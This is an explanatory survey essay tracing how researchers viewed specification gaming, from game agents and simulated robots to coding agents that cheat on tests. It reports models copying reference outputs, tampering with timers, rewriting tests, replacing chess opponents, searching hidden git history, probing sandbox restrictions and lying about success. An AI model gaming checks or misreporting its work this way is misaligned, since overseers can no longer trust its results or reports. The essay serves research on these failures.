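# How opinion shifted on classic specification gaming examples, from toy cases to coding agents

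## What were the classic examples of specification gaming?

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the literal wording of a task without achieving what its designer intended. For decades, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) regarded it as a nuisance in their experiments. From about 2016, some of them began to collect cases and treat them as evidence about the safety of more capable systems. The best-known cases come from video games, simulated robots and designs produced by artificial evolution. The idea is much older than computers. In *Specification gaming*, an article for the AI company DeepMind, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) compared it to the wish of King Midas, who asked that whatever he touched turn to gold and found that his food did too.

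### Rewards and proxies

Many of the examples come from reinforcement learning, a way of training a program by trial and error. The program, usually called an agent, observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Then the cycle repeats. The designer supplies the reward function, which is the rule that assigns the number. Training adjusts the agent's way of choosing actions so as to raise the total reward it can expect:

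J = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here r₁ is the reward at the first step, r₂ the reward at the second, and so on. E is the average over everything that might happen, and γ is a number, usually just below 1, that makes later rewards count slightly less. The formula includes nothing else about the task, so if the designer cares about something that the reward function omits, training does not optimize for it.

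Designers omit things because much of what they want is hard to measure. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), a briefing for policymakers, uses the example of a robot carrying a mug across a room. The "ideal specification" is what the designer has in mind, which is for the mug to arrive in reasonable time without anything breaking. The "design specification" is what the designer writes down, perhaps a formula with penalties for slowness and for coming too close to other objects. This formula is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real aim. The "revealed specification" is what the robot actually does.

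A proxy can work well until a system is trained hard to maximize it. Economists know this as Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) illustrates it with an imaginary cleaning robot. The amount of bleach the robot uses may ordinarily track how well it cleans, but a robot rewarded for using bleach can pour the bottle down the drain.

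In reinforcement learning, specification gaming is commonly called reward hacking. Amodei and colleagues imagined a robot that earns points for seeing no mess and hacks its reward by closing its eyes. Joar Skalse and colleagues formally defined the idea in 2022. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises their definition, a reward function is hackable if optimising it can lower the true reward, the quantity the designer cares about.

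Reward tampering is a narrower idea. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) distinguishes it from cases in which the reward function rewards the wrong behaviour, as when an agent runs up points under a badly chosen scoring rule. An agent that tampers changes or bypasses the mechanism that produces the reward. It might interfere with the human feedback behind the reward, the observations that feed into it, the code that computes it or the memory that stores it.

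### The boat race

CoastRunners is a video game about racing boats. Most players think the goal is to finish quickly, and ahead of the other boats if possible. But players earn points by hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. The AI company OpenAI included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games, assuming that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing.

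*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent in a boat-racing game that steered into an isolated lagoon. There it circled and repeatedly knocked over three targets, timing each pass to the moment they reappeared. The boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way around the course. It still scored on average 20 percent more than human players, and more than a boat could earn by completing the course normally.

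An example with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. Suppose a boat is at the mouth of the lagoon with 180 seconds left, and each target is worth 100 points. One loop of the lagoon takes 10 seconds and hits three targets. The finish line is 60 seconds away, with ten targets on the route. Crossing it earns a 500-point bonus and ends the run.

Circling earns 300 points every 10 seconds, so 1,800 points in a minute. Driving to the finish takes the same minute and earns 1,000 points from targets plus the 500-point bonus. Circling wins by 300 points, even in the last minute of the run, so a boat that maximises its score never finishes. In general, with p points per target, k targets in a loop of L seconds, and a finish F seconds away with n targets on the route and a bonus B, the boat should circle to the end whenever

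(kp / L) × F > np + B.

The obvious repair is a larger bonus. Doubling it to 1,000 points has an odd effect:

| Plan for the last 180 seconds | Bonus of 500 | Bonus of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the finish | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Circle to the end | 5,400 | 5,400 |
| Circle for 120 seconds, then finish | 5,100 | 5,600 |

The best plan now includes finishing, but only after two minutes in the lagoon. No fixed bonus, however large, can make the boat go straight for the line, because as long as there is time for another loop, the boat can gain 300 more points and still collect the full bonus afterward. These sums ignore the slight discount on later rewards. For the direct route to score highest, the bonus would have to shrink by more than 30 points with every second of delay and be worth more than 4,400 points to a boat that finished at once.

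Clark and Amodei suggested that agents might learn from human demonstrations, since nearly all human players head for the finish, or from occasional human feedback on how a run went. They also thought an agent might infer a common-sense reward function from many similar games, but warned that this inference could itself go wrong.

### A brick, an arcade game and a radio

The boat's designers used a game's existing score as the reward, but robotics researchers often write the reward themselves, which can lead to different mistakes. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The arm learned nothing when they rewarded only the finished stack, because random movements almost never produce one. So they added shaping rewards, which are smaller rewards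 for steps along the way. The published version gave 0.125 for reaching the brick, 0.25 for lifting it and 1 for stacking it.

While Popov and colleagues were designing these rewards, the arm learned to flip the brick over. The grasping reward used the wrong reference point on the brick. Krakovna and colleagues explained that the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face, which the arm could raise by turning the brick upside down, without lifting or stacking anything. In another failed version, the arm kept hold of the brick because letting go would have cut off the grasping reward before any stacking reward arrived. Popov and colleagues mentioned these failures in a single sentence, as a warning to design rewards carefully. With the corrected reward and some further help in training, the arm stacked the bricks in 95.5 percent of 1,000 trials.

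The example from the arcade game Qbert involved a bug in the game's software. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) trained neural networks to play the game with an evolution strategy, an alternative to standard reinforcement learning. Each round tested 798 randomly altered copies of a network on the game and blended the 50 best into the next network. One of the resulting networks completed the first level and then hopped from platform to platform, apparently at random. The game did not move on to the second level, but the platforms blinked and the score rose to almost a million points.

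*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) put the previous best score at around 24,000 and reported that even Qbert's original developers, who had worked on a different version, had not known of the bug. But the trick was fragile. The same network scored low in 22 of 30 test runs, which differed only in their opening conditions.

Krakovna later classed the Qbert bug as reward tampering because the game implemented its score incorrectly, whereas the boat race had a badly chosen score. That stretches the term, since the network triggered a bug in the game but did not alter the code that counted points. Krakovna herself added that nobody yet had a real example of an agent taking control of its reward channel.

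*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes the strangest of the well-known cases. The experiment tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output swings back and forth at a steady rate. The circuit was supposed to oscillate 25,000 times a second, using ten transistors and no capacitors. A computer set up each candidate design in real hardware and measured its output. Transistors rarely begin to oscillate by chance, so to get the process started, the scoring rule also rewarded a strong output signal, even if the signal was noise.

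Ten of the 20 runs produced true oscillators within 1 percent of the target. But some circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They had become radios, using tracks on the printed circuit board as an aerial and amplifying signals from nearby laboratory computers. These signals were steady enough during each two-millisecond measurement to earn a good score. Bird and Layzell were pleased because they were interested in how new sensors evolve, but the circuits would have been useless to an engineer who needed an oscillator.

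### The collections

Stories like these used to circulate by word of mouth. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers in digital evolution to submit them, and chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions. These researchers breed programs or designs by repeated copying, variation and selection. Some of the anecdotes describe surprising but valid solutions rather than gaming. The oldest gaming case concerns virtual creatures that Karl Sims bred in 1994 for speed over the ground. Many grew tall and rigid and fell over, which moved them quickly for a few seconds.

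GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs, scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. It "repaired" a broken sorting program by making it always return an empty list. This passed the tests because an empty list contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and the test code then gave full marks to that candidate and all its rivals. Charles Ofria wanted to remove any digital organism whose mutations made it copy itself faster, so he measured copying speed in a separate test environment. The organisms evolved to stop copying themselves when they received inputs specific to that environment, so they passed the test and kept multiplying faster outside it.

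In April 2018, Victoria Krakovna published a spreadsheet of specification gaming examples that merged earlier lists and accepted new entries through a form. It began with 30 examples. She included clear hacks and left out behaviour that was merely surprising or mediocre. By the time she reviewed the project, contributors had sent in 20 more examples, and she estimated that the project had taken her about ten hours. The April 2020 DeepMind article, of which she was first author, gave the total as around 60.

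In that article, Krakovna and colleagues also sorted the examples by cause. They blamed the boat race on reward shaping, treating the points for targets as extra rewards on the way to the goal. They noted that such rewards can change which behaviour is best unless they are "potential-based". Roughly, a potential-based reward adds points for progress and subtracts the same number when that progress is lost, so a boat that returns to its starting point gains nothing. They attributed the Lego brick example to an incomplete description of the final outcome, although Popov and colleagues had reported it as a fault in a shaping reward. Either label fits, since the faulty reward was for an intermediate step and also described that step poorly.

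Rewards learned from human judgement can also fail. In one experiment, a simulated hand was supposed to grasp an object but instead hovered between the object and the camera, so the human evaluator thought it had succeeded. Other examples came from simulator bugs, such as one that let a walking robot hook its legs together and slide along the ground. Krakovna and colleagues conceded that such bugs may look irrelevant to the real world, but they attributed the failures to the designer's false assumptions. The designer of a traffic management system, for example, might assume that the routing software has no security holes. The last cause was reward tampering, for which they gave only hypothetical examples, such as an advanced system that takes over the computer it runs on and sets its own reward.

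The people who collected these examples agreed that they were more than blunders by careless individuals. Clark and Amodei wrote that it is often difficult or infeasible to state exactly what one wants from an agent, so designers fall back on "imperfect but easily measured proxies". Amodei and colleagues had already argued that bad objectives have general causes which deserve research. Krakovna found the length of the list persuasive, because people who heard a single example tended to answer that one could close that loophole, and fifty examples made that answer harder to give. Lehman and colleagues were more relaxed, noting that in the GenProg cases, better scoring rules or a ban on certain behaviour eventually led to properly repaired programs.

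Krakovna and colleagues accepted that gaming can be a good sign when someone is only testing a learning algorithm, because it shows that the algorithm can find unexpected ways to a high score. They had no objective way to distinguish the flipped brick from Move 37, the move by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo that astonished experts in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. The difference is whether the specification was right. They therefore predicted that a small error in the specification could matter more as algorithms improve, because a weak algorithm may miss an intricate loophole and end up with something close to the intended behaviour, while a stronger one finds the loophole. Amodei and colleagues had likewise expected reward hacking to become more common as agents and their environments grew more complex.

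## Why did many researchers think the examples showed little?

Between 2016 and 2022, researchers disagreed about how much examples like the boat circling its lagoon or the arm flipping its brick showed about more capable AI, though few disputed that these things had happened. The bluntest objection, that the examples were contrived or were mere simulator bugs, seems to be recorded only by people who set out to answer it. Krakovna and colleagues, for instance, raised the point about simulator bugs themselves before replying to it. Other doubts are better documented, and some came from people who were themselves worried about AI safety.

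### Closing the loophole

Krakovna used her fifty examples to answer people who thought a designer could simply close the loophole. But a sceptic could reply that designers had closed the loopholes in many of the fifty, as Popov and colleagues had with the flipped brick. Whether such repairs ever end is partly a mathematical question, which Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) took up in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*.

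They compared policies. A policy is a rule that gives, for each state an agent can be in, the probability of each action. Let J₁(π) be the total reward that policy π can expect under the true reward function, and J₂(π) the total under the proxy. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

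Switching from π′ to π raises the proxy score and lowers the true one. If the set contains no such pair of policies, the reward functions are unhackable.

Skalse and colleagues gave the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would rather have the other two cleaned. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable, because the kitchen is worth no more to the owner than either room the proxy counts.

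This works only because the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can also clean a room with some probability, the proxy can score a worse plan higher. For example, cleaning only the attic, with probability 0.5, earns 0.5 on both the proxy and the true measure, while always cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true measure.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is general. Their theorem covers any environment with finitely many states and actions, and any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means that it includes some policy along with every sufficiently small adjustment to its action probabilities. If two reward functions are unhackable on such a set, and neither gives every policy the same score, then they rank all the policies in the same order. So a proxy that ranks the policies differently from the true reward is hackable,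 unless one of the two gives every policy the same score.

The proof rests on the fact that expected reward is a weighted sum:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a)

Here R(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, and F(s, a) is the expected number of times policy π takes that action there, with later visits counting for less. Each policy is therefore a point in a space of visit counts, and each reward function has a direction in that space in which its total rises fastest. Let u and v be vectors of length 1 in these directions for the true reward and the proxy, with an angle θ between them. Unless θ is zero, a small step along v − u raises the proxy total and lowers the true total, both in proportion to 1 − cos θ. From any point in an open set, a small enough step of this kind stays inside the set.

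Skalse and colleagues showed that the result still holds for the set of policies that score within any fixed margin of the best, and for policies that are almost free of randomness. The result fails for a finite list of policies, where some proxy is always unhackable without being constant or ranking the policies exactly as the true reward does. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) slightly corrects this last claim by requiring that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line. If they do, the only possible rankings are one order, its reverse and a tie.

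The theorem rules out a perfect patch, but a designer may not need one. Skalse and colleagues' definition counts a proxy as hackable if it misranks a single pair of policies, however unlikely training is to find them. They called this definition "arguably too strict" and noted that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to stumble on a way to solve climate change. They also wrote that people had usually managed to avoid reward hacking in practice, with some care. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a looser definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy.

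Experiments can measure how often gaming happens in practice. For *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling cars on a highway, setting social-distancing rules in an epidemic, giving insulin to a diabetes patient, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. Some proxies gave the wrong weight to the right considerations, some measured the wrong thing, and some measured the right thing over too small an area. Pan and colleagues trained agents on each proxy, varied the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, and then measured how well the agents did on the true reward.

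Larger networks tended to earn more proxy reward and less true reward. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell suddenly at a certain network size. In one traffic task, the aim was to keep commutes short, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Agents with small networks let their car merge onto the highway, which slowed the other cars a little. Agents with larger networks stopped their car on the ramp so that the more numerous highway cars never had to slow down. This raised the average speed but lengthened the average commute, because the passengers on the ramp were stuck. Pan and colleagues also tried longer training, finer control and better observations, each in one task, and these changes also tended to lower the true reward.

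A designer might not have predicted the gaming. In most settings that Pan and colleagues checked, the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated, even when the agent was gaming the proxy. They also built simple detectors that compared an agent's actions with those of a trusted agent. Each detector scored below 60 percent on at least one task, where random guessing would score 50 percent.

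But Pan and colleagues wrote the flawed proxies on purpose, and four of the nine did no such damage. The diabetes case is debatable too. The larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, which counted as a failure only because the true reward was the cost to a poorer patient. Still, waiting for loopholes and then closing them looks like a weak plan if the damage can arrive suddenly and the detectors miss it.

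### "Blindingly obvious"

Researchers who trained such agents could find the examples too familiar to argue about. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, Irpan (2018) recalled being annoyed by OpenAI's article on the boat race. Irpan, who was working in robotics, agreed with its point but found it "blindingly obvious" and thought the article made too much of one example.

He gave many other examples. A colleague's agent learned to walk out of bounds because ending the run with no reward was better than continuing and risking a penalty. Another researcher wanted a simulated robot hand to hammer in a nail, but it punched the nail in instead. When the researcher added a reward for picking up the hammer, the robot picked it up and threw it at the nail.

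Irpan admitted that he had heard these stories second-hand, but he also cited a documented case from 2017 that a flaw in a simulated world cannot explain. The software company Salesforce trained a program to summarise text, using an automatic score called ROUGE as the reward. The program scored highest of the models the company compared, but it wrote disjointed fragments, and the company chose a different model.

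Irpan nevertheless wrote that "Reward hacking is the exception." In his experience, agents more often got stuck in a poor local optimum, a behaviour that earns some reward and that small changes do not improve. For example, a simulated two-legged robot rewarded for forward speed learned to travel on its back. Irpan guessed that it first learned to fall forward, which earned more than standing still, and then to flip, which earned slightly more. By then, pushing itself along on its back was easier to learn than getting up and running. Running would have earned more reward, so the robot had failed to maximise its reward rather than gamed it.

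A funny video of a robot doing the wrong thing may show nothing about its reward function. Irpan, though, was describing how often things went wrong with the training methods of 2018. Better training should help a robot that is stuck on its back, but in five of Pan and colleagues' nine cases, more capable agents did worse by the true measure.

Irpan also changed his mind, grudgingly, about the boat race video. He had accepted its lesson from the start, but he came to see its value for teaching. When he looked for a video of a misspecified reward for his own essay, he found the boat race the most compelling, and he noticed other people using it in presentations. He conceded that the article had been a good one. He was tired of stories about superhuman machines that turn everything into paperclips, and saw no need to speculate so far when "present-day examples happen all the time".

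### A different kind of AI

Another doubt was that the examples came from the wrong kind of machine. It came up in the comments on *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, a 2020 post by the safety researcher Evan Hubinger. Hubinger expected the first very advanced AI systems to be much alike. He thought this made it unlikely that people would get a "warning shot" of AI deception, meaning a failure that alerts them before something worse happens. One commenter replied that failures in training should count as warning shots, and gave the boat race as an example. The commenter called it "a minor warning shot" about faulty reward functions, but wondered why it had been so influential.

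A second commenter thought the boat race was already evidence that AI systems "will be misaligned by default", meaning that without special effort they will pursue something other than what their designers want. The first commenter called it "hardly strong evidence". Many experts doubted that existing methods would ever produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities. The boat race gave them almost no reason to think that an AI built some other way would lack common sense. Researchers who did expect AGI from existing methods usually already agreed that misalignment would be very bad. If that is right, the boat race was unlikely to change many minds in either group.

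Bird and Layzell's radio and GenProg's empty lists came from artificial evolution rather than reinforcement learning. But in all the examples, a search procedure looked for whatever scored highest. Nothing in the boat or the brick-stacking arm represented what the designer had wanted, so the examples could not show how a machine that did understand its designer would behave.

The two commenters also disagreed about what it would take to persuade people. The second had reserved the term "warning shot" for events in which someone died or millions of dollars were lost, because people who ignored the evidence would need a shock. The first, who presented this view as guesswork, thought that real harm would help but was not necessary. Politicians, in this view, would act on a consensus among experts and a simple explanation of what could go wrong. Experts would follow other experts or evidence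 they found compelling, which could include a failure caught in training. Another reply contrasted studying reactor meltdowns in a laboratory with having Chernobyl as an example. The second commenter eventually moved towards the first's view, mostly out of deference to someone who talked to AI experts more often.

### Toy cases and early warnings

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, complained that arguments for AI risk relied on toy cases, by which he mainly meant thought experiments. In his talk *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Garfinkel (2018) criticised the arguments of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned that advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe. His chief example was the paperclip story, in which a factory owner tells a superintelligent machine to maximise production and it uses up the world's resources. Garfinkel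 found such scenarios hard to connect with the way people build AI. He recommended *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei and colleagues, in the same talk, so he was not dismissing research on faulty rewards.

Ben Garfinkel noted that people cannot write down an exact rule for recognising a face, yet they can train a machine to do it. The difficulty of writing down human preferences might therefore matter less than the classic examples suggest. He developed the point in a 2020 interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). A house-cleaning robot rewarded only for removing dust would rip open cushions and throw away dusty valuables. Its designers would notice long before it became powerful, and nobody would want to use it. To make a useful robot, they would first need a better way to convey what they wanted. He also expected that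 a machine trained on people's responses to spoken commands would learn to interpret commands sensibly.

Garfinkel even used one of the classic examples, the simulated robot hand that hovered in front of the camera, to support his case. He thought it showed that crude forms of deception would probably appear early, while they were still harmless, and give researchers time to respond.

Garfinkel's reassurance depends on gradual progress and visible failures. He put the chance of a very large jump in AI capabilities below 10 percent, though he admitted that the number was somewhat made up. He also accepted that people would find it harder to judge an AI that planned cities than one that cleaned houses, so a subtly wrong aim might escape notice. The sudden drops in true reward that Pan and colleagues found are another reason for caution. But they are only modest evidence against Garfinkel, because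 they appeared between separately trained networks, which a careful developer could compare before using any of them.

### From the boat to the chatbot

After OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, people could compare the boat with a very different machine. An argument that both show the same kind of failure appeared in the philosophical literature in 2023. It starts from the point that a bad result does not prove misalignment. A chess program that loses may simply be bad at chess, so one first has to rule out a lack of ability.

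Driving the boat to the finish takes no more skill than finding a precise loop through three reappearing targets. ChatGPT would sometimes write racist remarks or instructions for making a petrol bomb if the user asked it to play a role, and avoiding this seems no harder than writing fluent prose. In both cases a weaker system might even behave better, because a less capable agent might never find the loop and a less capable language model might not pick up a subtle stereotype from its training text. Small changes in the wording of a question could also improve a language model's answers, which suggests that the model already had the ability to give better ones.

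This was also a reply to the idea that a different kind of AI would escape the problem. The boat learned by reinforcement learning, GPT-3 (an earlier OpenAI model) learned only to predict text, and ChatGPT learned to predict text and then learned from human ratings. All three sometimes did things their designers did not want.

The argument works better for offensive text than for false statements. In January 2023 ChatGPT could insist that 47 was larger than 64, which looks at least partly like a lack of ability, and even on this argument more capable models might make fewer such mistakes. The argument also relies on a weak sense of "goal", in which a machine has a goal whenever assuming it has one helps to predict what it does. In that sense the boat and the chatbot could both have the wrong goal even if neither had any understanding of what its designers wanted.

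## What changed when language models began to write and run code?

By late 2024 language models were writing programs, and some of them cheated on the unit tests that checked their work. (A unit test runs a piece of code and compares the result with the expected one.) In *Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, a survey published on her blog on 28 November, Weng (2024) defined reward hacking much as earlier researchers had, as exploiting flaws in a reward function. Her definition covered both these models and the boat.

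Weng's definition of reward hacking covers the early game agents and robots, a coding model that changes a unit test in order to pass it, and another that edits the code computing its reward. She counted reward tampering as a form of reward hacking, though she noted that some researchers treat the two separately. Her examples also include the 2008 financial crisis, as a case of people gaming the financial system.

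Chatbots fit the definition because of how companies train them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers and a second model learns to predict the ratings. Training then pushes the chatbot towards answers that the second model scores highly. Hurried raters can approve answers that people don't want, and the second model can predict the ratings wrongly. Weng described an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF made answers more likely to win approval but not necessarily more correct. Raters made more mistakes after the training because the model had become better at defending wrong answers. The model's faulty programs also became more complicated and harder to check.

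Weng thought that models which rewrite their tests or echo a user's opinions were probably "one of the major blockers for real-world deployment" of more autonomous AI. Nobody can safely hand a programming job to a model if passing the tests no longer means that the program works. She complained that most earlier research had only defined reward hacking or shown that it exists, and that few people had studied remedies, especially for language models and RLHF.

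### METR's tests of o3

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found clear cases of reward hacking in OpenAI's o3 before its release. o3 is a reasoning model, trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in text before answering. METR tested it on tasks from HCAST, a benchmark of general autonomy, and RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research. Between 1 and 2 percent of o3's attempts included some reward hacking, according to a 2025 essay, *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*.

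In one RE-Bench task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The scoring code, which o3 could read, ran a reference solution and then o3's program on the same random test cases, compared the outputs and timed o3's program. o3 immediately wrote code that returned a copy of the reference solution's output instead of speeding up the calculation. In a comment in the code, o3 called this a "cheating route". The first version crashed, so o3 fixed it. Later o3 also tampered with the timing, which let it record any duration.

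In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had no real case of reward tampering. o3 later came close to one when it altered the clock that its score depended on, but METR was using the score to test o3, not to train it.

METR followed this with a June 2025 report, *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, which included an experiment on whether changes to the prompt could discourage reward hacking. Rogero (2026) reproduces the results in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The rate of reward hacking was 80 percent with the original prompt and stayed at 80 percent with "Please do not cheat" added. It fell to 70 percent with an instruction not to reward hack, and also with a statement that researchers would use the work to combat Alzheimer's disease. It rose to 95 percent with a request to use only methods that the task's designer likely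 intended.

All these figures are multiples of five, which would fit 20 runs per wording, and with so few runs the rise to 95 percent could be chance. The figures are also weak evidence of how often models cheat in general. The Alzheimer's prompt only makes sense for a task about speeding up model training, whereas the 1 to 2 percent figure is an average over two collections of tasks.

Other researchers reported similar behaviour at about the same time. In a chess experiment by the research group Palisade, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1-preview sometimes replaced the opposing program with a dummy or overwrote the board with a winning position. During a training run at OpenAI, a model meant to repair some code replaced a troublesome software library with a stub (a stand-in that does little or nothing), then did the same to 19 other files until all the tests passed.

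### Planted shortcuts

Isolated cases show that models can cheat but not how often they do. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, August 2026) measured this by planting shortcuts in data. The researchers gave seven coding agents tables of numbers and asked them to write programs that predict one column from the others. The agents could see their score on a public test set. The researchers then scored the same programs on a hidden set where the shortcut did not work.

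In one of the three tasks, many rows come from the same source, such as a single device, and the number to predict is

y = β·x + b + noise.

Here x is the row's 50 measurements, and β is a set of weights that a program can legitimately learn. The offset b is specific to the device and unrelated to the measurements. Suppose the weights give 10 for a row and the device's offset is 4. A program that uses only the measurements predicts about 10. A program that looks up the same device in the training data and averages its past values predicts about 14, which is right. But the hidden set contains only new devices, so this lookup can't work there.

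In another task, the public test rows had near-copies in the training data with the same answers. In the remaining task the answers were coin flips, so no honest program could expect to beat 50 percent. Each agent attempted the tasks 180 times, half of them with a warning against leaked data, duplicates, overlapping sources and similar shortcuts. Two language models judged the results. Averaged over both judges, the rates of reward hacking were:

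| Agent | Without warning | With warning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| All | 60.2% | 54.0% |

The rate was 57.1 percent overall, 82.5 percent on the device task, 72.5 percent on the near-copies, and 16.3 percent on the coin flips. Kimi's rate was low partly because it logged no experiments in 99 of its 178 judged runs.

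This rate doesn't measure deliberate cheating, because the judges were told to flag a program that did much worse on the hidden set even if ordinary optimisation had caused the gap. Without the warning, the agents knew only that they should get the best score and leave certain files and the test answers alone. The sample log in their instructions even listed "try target mean by group" as an everyday experiment. That is very nearly the shortcut in the device task, so an agent that took it had some excuse.

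The runs with the warning are harder to explain away, because the prompt had named the shortcuts. Among the runs that both judges flagged, six of the seven agents showed some awareness of the shortcut at least 88 percent of the time. But DeepSeek V4 Pro described the shortcut as a successful strategy in 77.9 percent of these runs and questioned whether it was valid in 1.1 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned it in 34.7 percent but still submitted the program.

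The bait accounts for much of the cheating rate. Before settling on this design, Prasad and colleagues tried five agents on autoresearch, an existing project in which an agent improves the training of a language model. They planted no bait and saw no clear cheating, even when they told the agents that a funding demonstration depended on the results or set impossible targets. On another benchmark, PostTrainBench, none of four runs cheated under the standard rules. After Prasad and colleagues deleted the rules against particular cheats, such as training on the test data, four of five runs cheated. These samples are tiny, but they suggest that how often an agent cheats depends heavily on which opportunities it has and what its instructions forbid.

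### Hard tasks with no way to cheat

Gui took nearly the opposite approach in *Coding or Cheating?* (November 2026), removing every known shortcut and recording attempts to find one. Coding benchmarks often give an agent an old version of a real project and ask it to fix a described fault. The project's version-control history, usually kept in git, may still contain the real fix, which was made later. Gui deleted all the later history, cut off the network and let the agents read the code but not change it.

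He gave nine models 20 tasks from the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM, and ran each model three times per task. He chose tasks at the edge of the models' ability, which they solve on some tries and fail on others.

Gui sorted the attempts by how far they strayed from normal engineering. The mildest attempts used ordinary git commands or the internet to look for later changes. More serious ones searched git's raw storage for changes that no longer had a name. The most serious ones searched the rest of the computer for a newer copy of the code or for the hidden tests, or probed the test environment's restrictions.

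Nearly every model tried to game at least one task. Gui gives no overall rate but lists the kinds of attempt for each model and task. MiniMax M2.7 and MiniMax M3.1 Flash each made flagged attempts on nine of the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on six, and Kimi K2.7 Code on one.

On two of the 20 tasks, no model tried to look for the answer. One task was to correct an email address in a copyright notice, and the other was to add a standard label for an image format. This fits Gui's view that models start looking for the answer when they get stuck. But he picked the tasks for their difficulty, so his results cannot show how often models do this in everyday programming. Some of the flagged commands also have legitimate uses. Gui conceded this for one FFmpeg task about a faulty build, where checking which software packages are installed is part of the job.

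That was the only flag against Claude Opus 4.8, and Gui concluded that recent Claude models no longer had the problem. Other evidence makes this doubtful. In June 2026 the coding-tool company Cursor had a model audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, another set of programming tasks. Rogero reports that the auditing model classified 63 percent of the successful repairs as coming from finding a known solution. Different definitions may explain part of the gap, since Gui counted listing a project's full history with a routine command as honest work. Even so, a clean result on one benchmark does not reliably predict a clean result on another.

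Figures for serious cases are much lower in ordinary use. The research group Transluce examined real coding sessions in August 2026, looking for agents that lied about their success or weakened the checks on their work. Rogero reports that Transluce found high rates of both, but that flagrant or highly consequential cases made up nearly 2 percent.

### Trial and error, or reasoning?

The boat-racing agent found the lagoon by trial and error. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* argues that recent models, by contrast, often reason about how they will be evaluated and then choose to cheat.

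One of Gui's transcripts shows the change. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was working on a timing fault in Linux's networking code. It reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark, that benchmark builders often copy the whole project, and that the fix might therefore still be in the files. It searched git's hidden storage, tried the network and looked for cached copies of the code, then gave up searching and wrote its own plan. The most serious case in Rogero's overview dates from July 2026, when OpenAI models attacked the AI repository Hugging Face and several other targets, apparently to cheat on their tests.

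Such cases weaken the objection that a machine with common sense would do what people meant. o3 used a method that its own output described as cheating, so the failure did not come from lacking the concept of cheating.

But deliberate reasoning explains only some of the cheating. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested models in eight settings, five of which involved no coding. In two of these, a customer service agent could withhold a feedback link from angry customers, and a sales agent could meet its quota by logging an invalid sale. Giving models more time to think increased cheating only a little on average, whereas a sharp increase would be expected if cheating always came from careful thought. Every model also had at least one setting in which more thinking time reduced cheating. Two Claude models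 cheated as much or more without written reasoning as with it.

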